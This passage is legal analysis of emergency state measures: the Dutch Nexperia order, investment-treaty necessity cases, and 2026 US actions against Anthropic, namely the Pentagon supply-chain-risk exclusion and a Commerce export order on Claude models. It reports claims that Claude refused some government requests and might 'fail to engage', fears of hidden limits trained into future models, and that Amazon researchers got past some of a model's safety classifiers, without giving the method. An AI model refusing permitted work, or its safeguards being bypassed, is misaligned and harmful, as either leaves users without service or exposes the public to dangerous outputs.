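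The chamber stated that its ruling did not concern the minister's order, which played no role in the decision. The ruling therefore does not support the claim that the order was necessary or proportionate. However, the minister confirms in *Beantwoording vragen over de situatie omtrent de ingreep bij Nexperia* (Karremans, 2025) that the state joined the court case and supported the directors' requests because suspending Zhang would make the order more effective.

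The court's measures were harsher for Wingtech than the minister's, since under them it lost the chief executive and its majority of votes. Waiting for the court would therefore not have spared Wingtech much, but the government would have avoided using an emergency power, and a judge would have heard evidence before anyone lost control of the company for long.

### China's response and the suspension of the order

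On 4 October China imposed export controls on Nexperia's Chinese sites. Customers could no longer receive chips from them without a licence, and the delays caused shortages. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that Honda and other carmakers had to halt production of some cars. Supplies began to recover after the United States and China reached a trade deal, announced on 1 November.

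Karremans suspended the order on 19 November. He cited the export licences China was now granting, progress in diplomatic talks, the Enterprise Chamber's measures, and the lack of any sign that Nexperia was continuing the conduct that had worried him. The company still had to tell him about any movement of equipment or knowledge between its sites.

Wingtech could cite that reporting duty as evidence that a milder measure was available. The government could reply that a report would not have stopped Zhang in September, and that the duty became sufficient only after his suspension. That reply is persuasive for the first days of the order but weaker for the following seven weeks, because Karremans said the danger receded once Zhang was gone. He kept the order because the directors might drop their case, but he could have suspended it and reinstated it if they did.

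The company remained divided after the order was suspended. The Chinese unit stopped following instructions from headquarters, and headquarters stopped sending it wafers. The order was meant to secure the supply of chips, but it had contributed to a shortage. However, China chose to impose the export controls, and Karremans maintained that Europe would have lost the factories altogether without the order.

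### How a court might test the order

Dutch law allows a firm to file an objection with the minister and then go to court. Dutch administrative judges can ask whether a measure was suitable, necessary and balanced, criteria that largely overlap with the four-part proportionality test. The closest European precedent is a German ruling about the oil company Rosneft.

In September 2022 Germany's economy ministry placed two German subsidiaries of Rosneft, which the Russian state controls, under a six-month trusteeship, with the energy regulator managing them. The subsidiaries held stakes in three refineries, including one at Schwedt that supplies much of Berlin's fuel. Germany's Energy Security Act allows a trusteeship if there is a concrete danger that, without one, a company will fail to perform its role and energy supplies will suffer.

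The Federal Administrative Court upheld the trusteeship on 14 March 2023. Banks, insurers and other business partners were withdrawing from the subsidiaries because of their Russian owner, which put the business at real risk of collapse. The judges held that the trusteeship was a temporary limit on property rather than an expropriation, and that it was proportionate. The ministry then renewed it every six months, and it was still in force in 2025.

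The Dutch government could point out that its order was milder, because Nexperia's managers stayed in charge. Wingtech could answer that the German statute required a concrete danger, while Karremans needed only a conceivable emergency. Because that threshold is low, a Dutch court might examine the evidence about Zhang more closely, if necessary in a closed hearing.

The order would probably pass as suitable, since the threat of prosecution gave directors a reason to refuse Zhang's instructions. Necessity would be harder to judge. Under the German formula, a reporting duty would fail as an alternative because it could not stop a transfer. A veto limited to transfers out of the group might have worked equally well, so the government would need to explain why it also had to control personnel and other activities. A court weighing the order's benefit against its harm would have to decide whether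 to count China's retaliation. Karremans has said he recognised beforehand that the order was sensitive for relations with China. Ignoring foreseeable retaliation would leave out the order's largest harm, but giving it full weight would let a foreign government make any measure disproportionate by threatening to respond.

### Grainger and the price of a takeover

The European Court of Human Rights would probably be more lenient. Its decision in *Grainger v. the United Kingdom* (2012) concerned Northern Rock, a British bank that survived a run in September 2007 with emergency loans from the Bank of England. Parliament nationalised it in February 2008. The compensation rules required the valuer to assume that the bank had no state support and was in administration, and he valued the shares at nothing.

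The shareholders did not contest the nationalisation, but argued that the assumptions were artificial and guaranteed that they would receive no money. The court rejected their complaint as inadmissible. It would accept a legislature's judgment on such economic questions unless that judgment was "manifestly without reasonable foundation". It thought Britain could refuse to pay shareholders for value that public support had created.

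Wingtech would have difficulty under that standard, particularly because it still owns its shares. It could distinguish *Grainger* because Nexperia had not needed a public rescue. The British decision also came from parliament after months of public debate, whereas one minister issued the Dutch order in secret.

### Wingtech's claims

By May 2026 Wingtech was preparing an international arbitration claim against the Netherlands for more than $8 billion. Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* cites the lawyer Onno Hennis, who thinks Wingtech is unlikely to recover the full amount. The standard for proving expropriation is high, and the Enterprise Chamber acted so soon after the minister that the Netherlands can attribute the losses to the court. That defence may be incomplete, since states are also responsible for their courts' actions, but Wingtech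 would then have to show that the court breached the treaty.

Wingtech is also seeking 8 billion yuan, about $1.1 billion, from Nexperia and others for carrying out the Dutch measures, as Zhang (2026) reports in *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*. A company that obeys an emergency order at home can therefore be sued for doing so. Canada protected banks from such lawsuits when it ordered them to freeze accounts, but that kind of immunity does not necessarily bind courts in other countries.

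Nexperia has brought its own claim in the Netherlands, seeking $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and Nexperia's Chinese unit, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). In November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber imposed further restrictions on Wingtech. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials will look for buyers for a majority or minority stake. If they sell a majority stake, the company-law case will have changed Nexperia's ownership, which the minister's order never did.

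### The "only way" rule in international law

If an arbitration tribunal found that the Netherlands had breached its investment treaty with China, the government might plead necessity. In international law this is an excuse for breaking an obligation, and it is much harder to establish than necessity under a proportionality test. The usual statement of the rule is Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. A state must meet all of these conditions:

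1. Its act was the "only way" to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril.
2. The act did not seriously impair an essential interest of the states protected by the obligation, or of the international community.
3. The obligation itself does not exclude the excuse.
4. The state did not contribute to the situation.

Article 25 excuses a breach only if the government had no lawful way to protect the interest. The commission's commentary says that the plea fails even if the lawful alternative would have been more costly or less convenient. A less-drastic-means test, by contrast, lets a government choose the mildest measure that works.

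### CMS and LG&E: one crisis, two results

Two American investors tested this rule against Argentina. In the 1990s Argentina had attracted foreign money to its gas industry by letting companies calculate their tariffs in dollars and adjust them for US inflation. During the economic collapse of 2001 and 2002 it ended both rights and converted the tariffs into pesos, which soon lost most of their value. CMS, which owned part of a gas transport company, and LG&E, which had stakes in three gas distributors, brought claims under the same treaty between the United States and Argentina.

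The *CMS* tribunal ruled against Argentina in May 2005 and awarded about $133 million. It accepted that the crisis was severe but did not think it had threatened total collapse. Economists disagreed about what else Argentina could have done, and the tribunal took that disagreement as enough to show that the government's measures were not the only way to respond. It also found that Argentina's own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis.

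In October 2006 the *LG&E* tribunal excused Argentina for the period from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003. It emphasised mass unemployment, poverty, deadly riots and the rapid fall of several presidents. It concluded that Argentina had to respond with an economic recovery programme, and did not require proof that each change to the gas tariffs was the only option. It expected the investors to prove that Argentina had caused the crisis, and found that they had not. LG&E later received about $57 million for losses outside the excused period. One arbitrator, Francisco Rezek, sat on both tribunals.

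The tribunals differed partly on the law. The treaty had its own clause permitting measures "necessary" to maintain public order or protect essential security interests. The *CMS* tribunal read the strict conditions of Article 25 into that clause, while the *LG&E* tribunal relied mainly on the clause and used Article 25 as support. In 2007 a review committee criticised the *CMS* reasoning, because a measure that the clause permits does not breach the treaty and so needs no excuse, but the committee lacked the power to overturn the award on that ground. A third tribunal, in *Continental Casualty* (2008), interpreted the clause by asking whether Argentina had reasonably available alternatives, which is close to the less-drastic-means test.

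The tribunals also differed in how broadly they described the measure. A government can show much more easily that it had to do something in a crisis than that a particular tariff rule was its only option. Likewise, the Netherlands might persuade a tribunal that it had to stop the transfers at Nexperia, but it would struggle to prove that a veto over the whole company was the only way, particularly as the Enterprise Chamber suspended Zhang within two days. Wingtech could add that the Dutch government had let Chinese investors buy Nexperia in 2017 without objecting on security grounds. Even if its plea succeeded, the Netherlands might still have to pay, because Article 27 of the same articles leaves open whether a state that acted out of necessity must compensate those it harmed.

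## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and the search for less intrusive measures

Two American procurement statutes are less strict than the "only way" rule in international law. Both allow the defence secretary to exclude a technology supplier from Pentagon work after finding in writing that this is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". On 3 March 2026 Pete Hegseth made that finding about Anthropic under both statutes. A federal judge in California overturned one of the exclusions in August, partly because she saw no sign that anyone had considered alternatives. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one.

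### The dispute over two limits

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 it adopted Claude Gov, a version for national security users. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), officials gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 they awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for this work permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it included the limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans that Hegseth later objected to.

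In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Amodei, its chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth held that a contractor should have no veto over lawful military operations. When he threatened in February to use the Defense Production Act, he named exclusion as the alternative.

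On 27 February, about an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced on social media that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal orders of 3 March were narrower, covering only the use of Anthropic's products in Pentagon work. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

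### Two definitions of supply chain risk

In 2010, Congress passed what is now 10 U.S.C. § 3252 because it feared that a global technology industry left military networks open to attack. The second statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The D.C. Circuit quotes its main provisions in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

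| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary; less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
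| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it in advance | Required in advance, unless an urgent national security interest calls for immediate action |
| Where a supplier can sue | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |

Anthropic had to bring two cases because § 4713 sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit. It filed both on 9 March.

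### Why the § 3252 designation failed

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation. On 27 August, she gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims.

The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael argued that Anthropic's contract terms amounted to an "operational veto" and therefore met the statutory definition of a supply chain risk. Lin disagreed because she read § 3252 as covering covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

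Michael had also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it could do neither. The model does not change once the Pentagon has installed it, and Anthropic cannot access it or shut it down. Each new version is a separately trained model, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it before approving it. Government lawyers later said that access to installed models was not their "true concern". They now feared that Anthropic would secretly build limits into a future version.

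That fear rests on a real difficulty with AI. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the lawyers told Lin AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like hardware. If tests can miss a hidden limit, the buyer must rely on the supplier's good faith, which is harder when they publicly disagree about how the military should use the product. But the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and it offered no evidence that its own tests would fail. In Lin's view, Anthropic differed only in that it had asked questions and explained its refusal in public. She held that stubbornness in negotiations does not make a supplier an adversary.

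### The missing discussion of alternatives

Hegseth's documents repeated the statutory sentence that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, but none discussed any such measure. Section 3252 also requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which measures he considered and why they would not suffice, but the six identical letters he sent omitted that discussion. Lin inferred that Hegseth had stated the conclusion without making the reasoned determination the statute requires. Michael later swore that the department had considered less restrictive means, but did not name any.

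As one alternative, Lin said the Pentagon could have used its ordinary purchasing powers to remove Claude from its national security systems, which Anthropic had offered to help with. The government replied in court that these powers would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, since its model might reach the Pentagon inside another firm's product. Lin noted that Michael's memo did not mention this problem and that existing rules appeared to cover it.

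The government's point was stronger than her answer suggests. The rule she cited as an example restricts subcontracts above $45,000 with firms that the government has suspended, debarred or proposed to debar. To use it, officials would first have had to start debarment proceedings against Anthropic, itself a serious step. The rule also exempts off-the-shelf commercial products. Debarment would at least have given Anthropic the standard procedural protections. In any case, officials had not compared the two routes before they acted. Lin's approach resembles that of the Canadian judges in the convoy case, who refused to consider explanations missing from the cabinet's written reasons.

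Lin also found other procedural failures. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He dated it 2 March, one working day after Hegseth announced the result. The government called these errors harmless. Lin answered that fuller information might have changed Hegseth's mind.

### Notice before the order

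The Fifth Amendment usually requires the government to hear a company before depriving it of a protected interest. Anthropic had no right to a Pentagon contract, but it had a right to compete for government work like anyone else. Lin held that the Pentagon had interfered with this right while also damaging Anthropic's reputation, which together trigger due process protection. She relied on *Hesai*, a D.C. Circuit decision of 18 August about a firm the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. The court held that the government must normally give notice, disclose its unclassified evidence and accept a written reply before it labels a firm a security risk.

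An urgent need to act can justify delaying a hearing until afterwards. Lin's example was a freeze on a suspected terrorist group's assets, where a warning would let the group move the money. The UK Supreme Court allowed for the same problem in *Bank Mellat*. Lin found no such urgency here, because Claude could not change once installed and the Pentagon decided when to install a new version. Secrecy did not justify failing to give notice either, since the government filed its entire record publicly. A hearing would also have been useful, because Anthropic could quickly have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to the model.

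The government argued that Anthropic could go to court or ask the Pentagon to reconsider. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may often use § 3252 without advance notice, for instance against foreign actors who lack due process rights. But Anthropic was an American company with a large federal business, so she required a specific reason for acting so quickly.

### The retaliation claim

Anthropic also argued that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for its speech. Once Anthropic had shown that its public statements were a substantial reason for the measures, the government had to prove that it would have taken the same measures without those statements.

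Government lawyers said the Pentagon would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract terms without speaking publicly. They pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years and that the government acted only after the refusal. Lin rejected this argument, mainly because of the government's own documents. Michael had written that the risk grew from a "potentially manageable" negotiation into an unacceptable threat, partly because Anthropic had become increasingly hostile in the press. The two limits had been in force for two years without anyone at the Pentagon recording a supply chain concern. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and said "we are very close here". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

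The breadth of the measures also counted against the government. Trump's order covered agencies with no role in national security. Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic, and asked Lin to assume that he had not meant it. She pointed out that he had never withdrawn the announcement and that defence contractors had begun to reassess their ties with the company.

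Anthropic lost its claim, based on the steel seizure case, that Trump had violated the separation of powers. Lin held that exceeding a statute does not by itself make a president's act unconstitutional, and that Anthropic had mentioned the relevant procurement laws only in passing. She also rejected its claims about agencies that had done nothing, and one claim about five agencies that had not made a final decision. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains that she cancelled the designation, made her earlier injunction permanent and refused the government even a short delay. The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude by lawful means.

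### The D.C. Circuit accepts a "clean break"

The D.C. Circuit had already refused to suspend the § 4713 exclusion on 8 April. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military technology during a war. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but promised a fast hearing rather than a suspension.

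On 25 September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, rejected Anthropic's whole challenge. The main issue was whether "manipulate" implies hostility, as Anthropic argued from the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" earlier in the same sentence. Katsas held that § 4713 depends on what a supplier does to a product, whatever its motive. He concluded that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse some tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him calling this a "certainty" while accepting that the company acted with "noble intentions".

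Katsas gave two examples of why the Pentagon might worry. Claude had refused some requests from government users, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas military operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his conclusion that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". Lin had been unimpressed by both examples. The refusals she examined came from the ordinary commercial version, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. In the dispute over the military operation, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude, but Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The incidents are reasonable evidence for Katsas's narrower point that a commander might be unsure what the model would do,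 but they do not suggest sabotage.

The two courts also viewed training differently. It was undisputed before Lin that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its Pentagon usage policy, but Katsas thought the company could enforce the same limits by training them into a model before delivery. The America First Policy Institute, the only outside group to file a brief supporting the Pentagon, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

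Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, suggested a less intrusive measure. If Claude did not meet the Pentagon's needs, the Pentagon could simply not buy it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* summarises the majority's two answers. Hegseth could reasonably choose a "clean break" over the delay, expense and uncertainty of reviewing Claude's uses system by system, and ending the contract would have carried as much stigma if the Pentagon had given the same security reasons for it. The judges also doubted that the stigma was serious, since investors reportedly valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion after the exclusion.

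The "clean break" reasoning has some force. Officials might not know in advance which requests Claude would refuse, and low-risk systems can feed information into critical ones. A system-by-system review would have let the Pentagon keep Claude for low-risk office work while removing it from weapons and operational planning, but in wartime a review that takes months is arguably not "reasonably available".

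Almost any tailored measure takes time and money, so a court that accepts delay and expense as objections without asking how large they are will rarely find a milder one available. The Pentagon had to find every system that used Claude anyway in order to remove it, so the extra work in a review would have been judging the risk of each use. The 180-day phase-out gave officials time to do some of that, which weakens the argument that there was no time to distinguish one use from another. The phase-out does not prove that the danger was invented, because removing a widely used tool overnight could itself disrupt operations.

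### Delayed notice and Judge Henderson's dissent

Section 4713 lets an agency delay notice if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, but the agency must then hear the supplier as soon as practicable. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026), the majority accepted the Pentagon's claim of urgency, pointing to the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute. The majority also held that the lack of an earlier hearing had not harmed Anthropic, because the company's later response did not change the outcome. The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026).

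A later refusal to reconsider is weak evidence of what would have happened at an earlier hearing. By June, Hegseth had publicly called his decision final and was defending it in two courts. The Pentagon's lawyers had also given up a central part of the original reasoning, but the decision stayed the same. This may mean that the remaining reasons were enough, or that no answer from Anthropic would have mattered. The majority's rule has practical appeal because it keeps courts from canceling urgent orders over mistakes that made no difference. But under this rule, the more firmly an official has made up his mind, the easier it is to show that a hearing would have been pointless.

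The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It agreed that Anthropic's public statements were protected speech but found "no causal connection" between them and the exclusion. The Pentagon had done business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy and had kept negotiating after it published calls for limits on AI. In the majority's view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential.

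Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Applying a common rule of interpretation, she read the general phrase at the end of the list, "otherwise manipulate", in light of the specific terms before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and limited it to subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor with lawful, openly stated restrictions must drop them or risk being labeled a national security threat. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach", according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

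Lawyers for government contractors share some of her concern. National Law Review points out that an online software provider can cut off a customer who does not pay, and almost any developer can change a program through an update. Either ability might now count as a supply chain risk. The Pentagon would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Because the definition is so broad, those findings are a contractor's main remaining protection, and the majority reviewed them leniently.

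### Whether ending the contract was a real alternative

Ending Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude from the Pentagon, because much of the department's access came through other companies' platforms, and defence contractors had built Claude into their own products. The Pentagon would also have had to tell each contractor to replace Claude, through contract changes or new purchasing conditions. That might have been slower than a single order under § 4713, and some contractors might have resisted. If the aim was to remove Claude from all military work within six months, the exclusion was probably more effective.

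A combination of ordinary measures could still have dealt with most of the danger the government described. The Pentagon could have refused to install new versions of Claude, which would have addressed the fear that Anthropic would hide limits in a future model. It could also have barred Claude from weapons and other critical systems immediately and let its contracts for other uses run out. Anthropic had offered to help with the transition. These measures might fail a strict "equally effective" test, because some Claude-based products would have stayed in use longer. Under the more flexible "reasonably available" standard, officials should at least have explained why the remaining risk was unacceptable.

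The majority's point about stigma assumes that the Pentagon would have announced the same security concerns when it ended the contract, but it did not have to. A buyer can switch suppliers because it wants different terms, and Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that other suppliers were willing to accept his. A formal designation also binds third parties. Before Lin's injunction, more than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. Its valuation in September is poor evidence that the label was harmless, because by then Lin's injunction had been blocking the wider measures for months.

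### What explains the different results

The different definitions explain much of the disagreement. Katsas accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, and said the two rulings were compatible because only § 3252 requires a bad motive. A judge could consistently hold that Anthropic was not an "adversary" but did "manipulate" its product.

The two courts were also reviewing different measures. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and an attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, which no statute authorised. Those orders were easier to see as punishment than a ban limited to Pentagon work. The D.C. Circuit ruled only on the § 4713 exclusion, including the Pentagon's decision in June to keep it.

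The courts split over less intrusive measures even though the two statutes word that condition identically, so the definitions cannot explain the disagreement. The evidence does not seem to have differed enough to explain it either. In both courts, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with installed models, and both courts knew that officials had kept dealing with the company. Lin wanted proof that officials had compared alternatives. The majority accepted that a reasonable secretary could prefer a quick and complete removal, and it gave Hegseth's judgment much more weight than Lin did on a matter of wartime procurement.

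On retaliation too, Lin saw the continuing contract talks as a sign that the security concern was not genuine, while the majority saw them as a sign that the Pentagon bore no grudge. Both inferences are possible, but Lin's better fits Michael's memo, in which he listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among the reasons the risk had increased. The majority's account better explains why the dispute escalated over a contract clause after years of criticism. A Lawfare commentary written soon after Hegseth's announcement took a position between those of the two courts, accepting that Claude raised some real concerns about supplier reliability but arguing that the findings the law requires did not hold up.

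The "clean break" reasoning is most persuasive for the first weeks of the exclusion, when officials were fighting a war and could not be sure what Claude would do. By the June review, they had had three months to learn which systems used Claude and for what. A court applying the French rule from the TikTok case would have expected them to spend that time looking for a narrower restriction, but the D.C. Circuit did not require this.

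### Where the cases stand

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, either by the same three judges or by the full D.C. Circuit. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* says the petition challenges the reading of "manipulate", the lack of notice and the rejection of the retaliation claim. Anthropic also argues that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's own due process decisions. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that American companies could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government opposed the petition on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

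Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought one likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

In the California case, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but never asked for an emergency suspension. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's account, dated 13 November, mentions no appeal against the August judgment.

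For now, Anthropic's victory in California protects its business with other agencies and with contractors for their non-Pentagon work. It does not return Claude to the Pentagon, because the § 4713 exclusion is enough to keep it out. A government lawyer told Lin in July that the department expected to finish removing Claude by 30 September, according to FedScoop's *Record ‘has gotten worse for the government’ in Anthropic dispute, judge says*. That was five days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling.

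## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

On 12 June 2026, while Anthropic was challenging its exclusion from Pentagon work, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the company's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the restriction 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

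### From the warning to the lifting

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share an underlying system that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

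Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the warning reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to act voluntarily, according to a Politico article cited in Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June and gave no details of the security concern.

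Reports differ on how long Anthropic had to comply. The law firm HSF Kramer says it had 90 minutes, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order took effect immediately. Anthropic's account is the better evidence because the company received the letter, and Reuters also described an order to restrict access at once. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* says both models were offline by midnight.

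The order required a licence before any "foreign person" could have access, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. It did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. The export regulations exclude lawful permanent residents from the term "foreign person", so the order was slightly narrower than the ban on all foreign nationals that Anthropic described. This made no practical difference to Anthropic because it had no reliable way to check anyone's status in real time.

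On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote again, exempting a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed offline. TechSpot's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* describes an earlier return of Fable 5 with nationality checks, but Anthropic's timeline does not include this step.

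The restrictions ended on 30 June. Lutnick's public post that day mentioned only Fable 5, and S&P Global (2026) later called the change a partial reversal. But *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes a company statement that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed adding more.

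### The power Commerce used

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department usually does this by publishing a rule. It can also privately tell a single company that a particular export needs a licence, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials have regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, with specific customers in mind.

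Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

1. Section 4817(b)(1) of the U.S. Code's title on national defence, part of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
2. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows a licence requirement when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

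Neither provision requires officials to find an emergency, hear the company first, set an end date or rule out milder measures. The letter was to stay in force until Commerce revised or rescinded it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic could apply for licences in the meantime but risked civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed.

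The act's opening statement of policy does say that the United States should use export controls "only to the extent necessary" and after fully considering their effect on the economy. South Africa's disaster law had similar wording, and the Supreme Court of Appeal there treated it as a strict limit on the minister. But the American wording is a statement of policy, which a company has no obvious way to enforce.

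Section 4817 also sets out a procedure for choosing which emerging technologies to control. Several departments take part, the public can comment, and officials must consider whether a control would be effective and how it would affect research in the United States. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter asking whether he had followed the required process and whether officials had first given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

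Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The claim that it needed no review is easier to defend under the military-intelligence rule, which allows individual notices, than under section 4817, whose procedure would have very little effect if Commerce could declare a technology "emerging" in a private letter.

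### Whether using a model is an export

Export rules normally apply when an item leaves the country. They also cover a "deemed export", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. When a Fable user in Toronto sends a question to Anthropic's servers and receives an answer, the model's weights and code stay on those servers.

Commerce had previously treated this kind of remote access as outside its powers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website, it said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the rules to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought Commerce lacked the power.

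The government could argue that access to a model can give away the technology itself. A rival can ask it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation that Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of using. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak. Under the regulations, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. Commerce has also said that potential access to technology is not in itself a release.

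*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggested another basis for the order. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use certain controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks, so a dangerous answer from the model might itself count as an export. This reading would justify controls on particular answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use. To defend the whole ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework plausible on its face, more so than the Pentagon's case for calling Anthropic a supply chain risk, but the facts were in dispute.

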